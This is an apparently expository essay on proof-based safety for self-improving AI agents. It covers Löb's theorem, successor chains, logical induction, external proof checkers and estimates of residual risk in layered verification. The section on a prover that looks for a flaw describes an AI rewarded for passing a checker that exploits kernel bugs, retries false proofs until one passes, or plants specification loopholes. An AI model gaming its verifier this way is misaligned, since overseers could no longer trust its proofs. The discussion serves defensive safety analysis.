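- (b) $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \rightarrow \chi) \rightarrow (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\chi)$.
- (c) $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$.

It also uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, built like Gödel's, for which $T$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$. Informally, $\psi$ means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

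1. $T$ proves $\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, which is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a), $T$ proves that it proves this. Using (b) twice, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
3. By (c), $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
4. With the assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
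5. By the other half of the equivalence, $T$ proves $\psi$.
6. By (a), $T$ proves $\Box\psi$, so by step 4 it proves $\varphi$.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which $\varphi$ is a contradiction.

Suppose the agent's payment limit is 200 dollars, and let $b$ be a payment of 300 dollars. $T$ proves that $b$ is not safe. If $T$ also proved $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b)$, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would prove that $b$ is safe and would therefore be inconsistent. So the old agent cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor acts on proofs in $T$.

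Adding the reflection principle for $T$ as an axiom creates a stronger theory, but the same problem arises when an agent and its successor both use that theory. A theory that included its own reflection principle as an axiom would prove every statement.

Limiting the length of proofs does not help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch, for agents that search only for proofs of at most $k$ symbols. If a theory proves, for all large $k$ at once, that $\varphi_k$ is true if it has a proof within this limit, then such a proof exists for every large enough $k$.

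### A chain of three successors

The old agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus the reflection principle for $T_k$. An agent that starts with $T_3$ can begin the following chain.

| Agent | Theory | What it can prove about a successor |
|---|---|---|
| $A_3$ | $T_3$ | Whatever $T_2$ proves is true, so $A_2$ is safe |
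| $A_2$ | $T_2$ | Whatever $T_1$ proves is true, so $A_1$ is safe |
| $A_1$ | $T_1$ | Whatever $T_0$ proves is true, so $A_0$ is safe |
| $A_0$ | $T_0$ | Nothing, because no theory is left below $T_0$ |

Building $A_1$ is one of $A_2$'s actions, so $A_2$ does it only if $T_2$ proves it safe. $A_3$ already accepts whatever $T_2$ proves, so it does not need to consider $A_1$ separately. After three steps, the chain reaches $A_0$, which can still act but cannot justify building a successor in this way. In general, a chain that starts in $T_n$ ends after $n$ steps.

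The limit is less severe than it sounds, because a designer could start at $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, and Peano arithmetic is strong enough for most proofs about software. But each agent must still use a weaker theory than its builder, which is strange when the goal is to build more capable agents.

### Chains that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also describes two ways to continue the sequence of successors forever. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that both keep every agent's theory at or above a strength chosen at the start.

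One way uses an infinite sequence of theories $S_0, S_1, S_2, \dots$, in which each $S_n$ consists of Peano arithmetic and the axioms

$$\text{if } n \text{ does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then } \Box_{S_{n+1}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$. For any particular $n$, $S_n$ can check the condition, so it proves the reflection principle for $S_{n+1}$. Every agent can therefore approve the next.

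The theories $S_n$ are consistent if set theory is. Suppose set theory were inconsistent, and let $k$ be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction. The extra axioms of $S_k$ would then hold trivially, so everything $S_k$ proves would be true. The same would follow for $S_{k-1}$, and so on down to $S_0$. This argument can be formalized in set theory. If some $S_n$ were inconsistent, set theory could prove that it was, and could therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

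However, an argument like Löb's shows that every $S_n$, though consistent, proves the false statement that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent's proof of a spending limit is still reliable because the limit is a Π1 statement, but this reliability doesn't extend to proofs that something will eventually happen. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point could leave this to its successor, which could leave it to the next, and so on forever, each with a proof that a later agent will press it. Fallenstein later found a sequence of theories in which each proves only true statements and proves that the next theory is consistent, which is enough for Π1 limits.

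The draft's other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory, $U$. This theory has a constant $\kappa$, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and the axioms

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \left(\Box_U\,\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa-1)\right)$$

To use it, we can have each agent act only if $U$ proves no violation will occur in the next $\kappa$ steps. Suppose that building a successor takes one harmless step. If $\kappa$ is 0, the builder has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor's proof about $\kappa$ steps guarantees $\kappa - 1$ safe steps, and the building step brings the total to $\kappa$. The builder can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory and rule.

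$U$ is true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for. Its new axioms hold trivially when $\kappa = 0$, and if $U$ is true for one value of $\kappa$, its axioms are true for the next. This argument lets a person conclude that no violation will ever occur, but the agents cannot reach that conclusion the same way, because $U$ does not even prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0.

### Probability instead of proof

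Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In the same year, Paul Christiano and co-authors proved that it is possible to assign a probability $P(\varphi)$ to every sentence $\varphi$, including sentences about $P$ itself, so that for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \quad \text{implies} \quad P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

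An agent with these beliefs knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. Because it doesn't know them exactly, it avoids a paradox involving a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to $P(G) < 1/2$. If $P(G)$ were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and give $G$ probability 1. If $P(G)$ were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that $G$ is false and give it probability 0. So $P(G)$ is exactly 1/2, and the agent cannot tell whether it is slightly less. Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation produces such a $P$.

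In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices for bets and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount. As a result, it has a form of self-trust. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 90%, its current probability for that statement is at least about 90%.

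This holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that the algorithm's early beliefs "can be almost anything". It also concerns beliefs, while the builder needs to know how its successor will act. They therefore study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, and prove that under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some of these assumptions are severe. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its best option correctly before it knows which option that is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before choosing it.

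The theorem would preserve an agent's bad properties as well as its good ones, so somebody still has to show that the first agent is safe. Demski is still working on the problem. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he represents human intellectual progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other.

### Changing the logic or the meaning of consistency

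*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, because their axioms contain Löb's three conditions. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency. Löb's proof needs only the three conditions and the sentence $\psi$, so any such logic must omit at least one of them.

Dan Willard's theories prove their own consistency by using very weak arithmetic, which does not prove that every two numbers have a product. Describing proofs about proofs requires turning long strings of symbols into much longer ones. Without multiplication, the theory cannot prove that the longer strings exist, so the usual proof of Gödel's theorem fails. Some of Willard's theories also use a restricted definition of proof. Losing multiplication would be a serious drawback for an agent, because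 ordinary reasoning about software relies on it.

Sergei Artemov keeps Peano arithmetic but disputes what a consistency proof has to show. On his reading, Peano arithmetic is consistent if each particular derivation fails to prove a contradiction. He gives a method for proving this about any derivation and proves in Peano arithmetic that the method works. Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof in Peano arithmetic of the single formula $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$.

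Some guarantees of this kind are worthless because even an inconsistent theory can give them. Any of the usual theories can prove that, for every derivation, it has a proof that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. If the derivation does not end in one, the theory can check this. If it does, the theory proves everything, including that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Artemov's method proves more than this, but it still treats derivations one at a time, whereas the builder has to approve all its successor's proofs in advance.

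### Climbing to stronger theories

People can also move up the sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$ to stronger ones. Turing studied such progressions in the 1930s, adding at each step a statement that the previous theory is consistent. Around 1960, Solomon Feferman studied them using stronger reflection principles.

Panigrahy describes them as a sequence of verifiers, $V_0, V_1, V_2, \dots$, each of which accepts more programs as certain to halt than the one before. The sequence continues past the numbered verifiers. One more program can accept whatever any of them accepts, and adding a reflection principle to that program gives a stronger one. Mathematicians label these later stages with infinite ordinals, starting with $\omega$ for the first stage after all the finite ones, then $\omega+1$, and so on.

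No theory in the progression is final, because anyone who trusts a theory also has reason to accept its reflection principle, and adding that principle gives a stronger theory. Panigrahy says that this "doesn't really seem like an assumption".

Turing proved that every true Π1 statement has a proof at some version of stage $\omega+1$, and Feferman proved a similar result for all true statements of arithmetic. A stage beyond the finite ones depends on a program that lists the earlier theories, and many programs can do this. Turing's proof uses a program that lists them properly only if the statement in question is true. We would therefore have to know that the statement is true before we could know that the resulting theory is trustworthy, so these results do not remove the difficulty raised by Gödel's first theorem.

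An AI cannot use its current theory to justify moving to a stronger theory, because a consistent theory cannot prove a stronger one consistent. An agent at level $\omega$ can choose any finite level for its successor, so nobody has to fix the length of the chain of successors at the start, but the chain still ends.

### Checking each successor from outside

The obstacle arises only when an agent has to accept proofs it has not seen. For any particular file $p$ and statement $\varphi$, $T$ does prove

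$$\mathrm{Prf}_T(p, \ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi$$

For any specific $p$, $T$ can prove the implication "if $p$ is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$." If $p$ is a proof of $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. If it is not, $T$ can check this and refute the "if" clause. Löb's theorem concerns the claim that *some* proof exists.

"Paradoxes of rational agency" therefore suggests using the second agent only to find proofs and forbidding it from acting. The first agent can check each proof and then act on the result itself. An agent that modifies itself could similarly rewrite only some parts of its code.

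An outside checker lets this arrangement continue indefinitely. The checker is a program that none of the agents can change, and it verifies each new agent's proof in $T$ that the agent meets a fixed specification. The hundredth successor needs the same kind of proof as the first, in the same theory. The people running the checker assume once that $T$ is consistent, so no agent has to prove it. Yampolskiy himself wanted each generation to produce a safety proof "for external examination".

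*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small working example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets users change how it applies functions. Before a change is allowed, Lean's kernel must accept a proof that everything that already worked will still give the same result. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies the number by its arguments, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. This check rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Accepted changes can build on one another without weakening the guarantee. However, the rule would also block a correction to any existing result that was wrong.

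An outside checker does not solve the builder's original problem. The checker needs a proof about the successor's actual code, and knowing that the successor acts only on proofs in $T$ is still not enough. If the successor contains a large neural network, that proof may be impossible for anyone to find. One solution is to keep the proof-checking gate outside the agent, so that a single proof covers every successor.

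The checker will also reject some good successors. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program that always gives an answer can approve exactly those updates that improve an agent. Their counterexample is an update that runs the approval program on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected. Letting the program use randomness with a bounded error rate does not help, nor does asking it to find just one improvement in a list of proposals. This limitation is tolerable in a safety checker, because rejecting a good successor slows progress but breaks no safety rule.

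The approval program can give exact answers if it runs a finite list of candidates for a fixed time and considers only their scores in that time. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this score rises at every step while true performance falls. A fixed specification has a similar weakness, since every successor might respect the 200-dollar limit while buying worse things than the one before.

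The theory and the specification also have to stay fixed unless people decide to change them. A successor may propose a faster checker, and $T$ can often prove that the new program accepts only proofs in $T$. People have done this for other verified checkers. If the successor proposes a stronger theory, people have to judge that theory for themselves.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. The agent behind a payment gate is a counterexample because it can keep changing without losing its certificate, though the gate itself must stay the same or get a new proof whenever it changes.

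Current self-improving agents mostly avoid Löb's theorem by not requiring proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher benchmark scores. The paper reports that a version's score does not reliably match its potential for further improvement. An operator of such an agent has evidence of how well each version did on the benchmark, but no proof of what the next version will do.

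## Estimating the doubt that remains

A proof about the payment gate is better evidence than a benchmark score, but the kernel may be faulty or the specification wrong. If every check needs a further check, these doubts might seem to accumulate until the proof is worthless. David Hume argued in 1739 that reasoning alone would destroy every belief in this way.

### Doubts about doubts

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume starts from the fact that even expert mathematicians make mistakes. Someone who has finished a proof should therefore consider how often they have been wrong before and lower their confidence accordingly. But they may have misjudged their own reliability, so they must lower it again, and again for a possible mistake in that correction, without end. Hume thought that infinitely many reductions would leave "nothing of the original probability". He could find no error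 in the argument, and concluded that people keep their beliefs only because human nature stops them from following it through.

Infinitely many doubts can have a small sum, so it is an error to conclude that an infinite regress of verifiers must leave a large total doubt. If the doubts are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to 0.0111…, which is less than 0.012.

The doubts do not even have to shrink. A mistake in judging one's own reliability doesn't make the proof wrong. Suppose each judgement has a 99% chance of being right if the judgement about it is right, and a 50% chance otherwise. If $x$ is the probability at one level, the probability at the level below is

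$$0.99x + 0.5(1-x) = 0.5 + 0.49x$$

Starting from certainty, this gives 99%, then 98.5%, then 98.3%, and it never falls below 98%, however many levels we add.

A favourable check can also raise confidence. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, traces this reply to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof. Millican contrasts a bet that pays only if four horses all win with four witnesses who report the same event. Adding a horse makes the bet less likely to pay, while adding a witness usually gives more reason to believe the event happened. The layers beneath a safety proof are like the horses, since the kernel, the compiler and the specification all have to be right, whereas a second program that checks the same file is like another witness.

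Millican's main objection is that nobody has a duty to keep adding levels. His example is a person who solves quadratic equations correctly 95% of the time and would lose 1,000 dollars by getting one wrong, so insurance against a mistake is worth 50 dollars to them. Reviewing their past results might change the 95% to 97%, and the value of the insurance to 30 dollars. But assessing how well they judge their own record would help only if they also had a record of such judgements, and hardly anyone does. This seems right, and it applies to the company. If the company thinks the chance of a wrong specification is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 40, it can use the average, 1 in 16, and stop there.

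### Adding up the layers

If layer $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one layer fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because cases where two layers fail together count twice in the sum. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a similar method, the "sum of doubts", for structured arguments that an AI system is safe. It calls the method simple but fairly pessimistic, and well suited to small arguments that already deserve high confidence.

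The following figures for the payment gate are purely illustrative.

- The kernel wrongly accepts the proof because of a mistake of its own: 1 in 1,000.
- A second checker wrongly accepts it because of a mistake of its own: 1 in 100.
- A shared cause, such as a confusing rule that both programmers misread, makes both accept it wrongly: 1 in 10,000.
- The specification is wrong: 1 in 20.

If the checkers' own mistakes are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 cases. Adding the shared cause raises this to 1.1 in 10,000, so the total risk is at most $0.05 + 0.00011$, or 5.011%. The table compares this with other choices, assuming the company would lose 100,000 dollars if any layer failed.

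| What the company does | Total risk at most | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the kernel alone | 5.11% | – |
| Adds the second checker | 5.011% | 99 dollars |
| Adds a third checker, also wrong 1 time in 100 | 5.01001% | 1 dollar |
| Keeps two checkers and halves the risk of a wrong specification | 2.511% | 2,500 dollars |

The last two rows show improvements on having two checkers. On these figures, an afternoon rereading the specification is worth far more than a third checker. Even a perfect third checker, unaffected by the shared cause, would be worth only 11 dollars.

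Here the probability of correctness levels off at about 95%, however many checkers of the same kind the company adds. Yampolskiy's claim that checking the checkers yields an "asymptotically increasing probability of correctness" suggests that it would approach 100%. A fuller calculation would also include the compiler, the hardware and the gate's connection to the bank.

### What measured error rates show

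The figure of 1 in 20 for the specification may be too optimistic. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand, without proofs. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50, or 22%. For another seven papers, the published theorem itself was false as written, usually because of a trivial omission. One theorem about polynomials, for example, fails when there are no variables.

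Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody had found another by October 2026. They also report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections. A spending limit is far simpler than a research theorem, so 22% is probably too high for the payment gate. A specification for a complicated AI system could easily be worse, since its reviewers would have no published theorem to compare it with.

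Human refereeing is the natural comparison, but there is surprisingly little data on it. Yampolskiy repeats an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) gives a similar figure, based on 84 of the algebraist George Bergman's reviews of published papers. By Lamport's count, Bergman, an unusually careful reader, reported a serious error in 28 of the reviews, and in 11 of those the result was wrong. Lamport had earlier said in talks that a third of papers contain false *theorems*, a mistake he corrected in *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019). The sample of reviews is small, not random and from a single field, and deciding what counted as an error took some judgement.

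Papers about AI do no better. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of the papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect the results or how readers interpret them. People checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. GPT-5 also missed 40% of the mistakes planted to test it.

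A kernel is much better than a referee at catching invalid steps, but a person still has to judge the theorem statement. The 22% error rate after human review is closer to Bergman's one third than to any rate we would expect from a kernel.

### When the prover looks for a flaw

All these rates come from people who were trying to be right, whereas a dishonest supplier, or an AI rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof, may be trying to get a false proof accepted.

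Suppose a kernel has a bug that only one in a billion ordinary proofs would trigger. Honest users could rely on it for decades without trouble, but a supplier who knows about the bug can trigger it every time. The company's risk is then roughly

$$P(\text{a usable flaw exists}) \times P(\text{the prover finds it}) \times P(\text{the prover uses it})$$

where each factor assumes the ones before it. The bug's rarity in honest use affects this only by making the flaw harder to find. Years without a false proof are therefore weak evidence about a kernel that a capable AI has just begun to attack. The relevant quantity is closer to what *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety arguments, calls the "probability of perfection", meaning confidence that a system has no faults at all.

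The company also can no longer multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100. If the supplier knows a flaw in each checker, one file may exploit both, as the Collatz disproof did. Suppose each checker has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a flaw that the supplier can find and use. Even if these chances are independent, there is a 4% chance that both checkers are vulnerable, which is nearly as large as the risk from the specification. A third checker with the same odds would reduce this to 0.8%, so it is worth running against a dishonest prover even though it hardly helps with an honest one.

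A prover can also benefit from a verifier's errors without understanding them. If each false proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the verifier, an AI that makes 10,000 independent attempts and submits whatever passes will get at least one false proof accepted about 63% of the time.

The company can make such attacks harder by running a checker that the supplier could not have tested the file against, such as a version released later. It should also write the specification itself, since the supplier could plant a loophole there more easily than find a bug in a kernel.

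### Claims of very small risk

Even without dishonesty, a possible flaw in an argument limits how small a risk the argument can establish. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, distinguish the risk of a catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, $r$, from the risk if it is flawed, $s$. If the argument is flawed with probability $f$, the overall risk is

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

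A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only $r$. Suppose its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues apply this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An analysis of one collider put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument did have a flaw. It relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would be here to observe the alternative. The experts had missed this, although Tegmark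 and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, discussing black holes at a later collider, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No single argument could justify so much confidence. Several independent arguments help, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. The published analysis of that collider gave three such arguments, with each later one covering the case in which the previous one was wrong.

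For a formal safety proof, $r$ is zero, so all the risk is in the second term. With the illustrative figures, $f$ is at most 5.011%. If a failed layer led to overspending one time in ten, the gate would have about a 0.5% chance of overspending. Ord and colleagues exclude deliberate fraud, so a company that suspects its supplier should use a larger $f$.

### How much assurance the stakes require

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes an extremely strict standard for a general AI that could wipe out humanity. The risk should be no greater than that from natural mass extinctions, which Kornai puts at one every $10^8$ years. A processor running at the fastest speed that physics might allow would perform $10^{56}$ operations a year, so it would be allowed at most one fatal error in $10^{64}$ operations. This limit is so small mostly because of the assumed speed. At the $10^{17}$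 operations a year that Kornai gives for computers of the time, it would be one in $10^{25}$. Both limits amount to a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, which is a more useful way to state the standard.

Kornai compares this with an error rate of at least one per million papers in mathematics and physics, based on three known errors in at most three million papers. This lower bound is very weak, since Bergman reported 28 errors in 84 papers. A rate per paper is also hard to compare with a rate per operation.

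The paper's advice to rely on short proofs is more helpful. Kornai imagines a bet that pays 100 dollars if a theorem's proof is correct and kills the bettor if it is not. Few people would bet on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof spans 20,000 pages. Most people who know the proof of Sylow's first theorem, a basic result about finite groups, would readily take the bet. That proof takes 350 lines in Coq, and the payment gate's induction is even shorter.

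But confidence in a theorem does not carry over to the system it describes. Kornai hopes to formalize an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that any agent that can reason and act on purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Even a flawless proof would restrain an AI only if the AI recognised people as such agents and acted on the conclusion. Kornai discusses both as unsolved difficulties.

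Ord and colleagues show how to derive a standard from the stakes. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety of an AI system with such stakes rested on a proof as doubtful as the one in the example, the chance of disaster if the proof failed would have to be below 3 in a million, and the proof gives no reason to believe that. Experience could hardly supply the evidence either, because showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1.5 in 10 million would take about 20 million independent cases without one. A short theorem might deserve that much confidence as mathematics, but no safety proof for a deployed AI system deserves nearly as much.

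Ord and colleagues argue that such a strict standard would not prohibit ordinary actions just because any action has some tiny chance of causing a disaster. In their example, dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than *not* dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

When the stakes are high, it therefore makes sense to add safeguards that would still work if the proof failed. The company could ask its bank to enforce a separate 200-dollar limit. If the bank's limit failed one time in 100, independently of the gate, the chance of both failing would be about 0.05%, compared with 5% for the gate alone. No number of extra proof checkers could reduce the risk that far. The bank's limit would not help if the company had asked for the wrong amount in both places.
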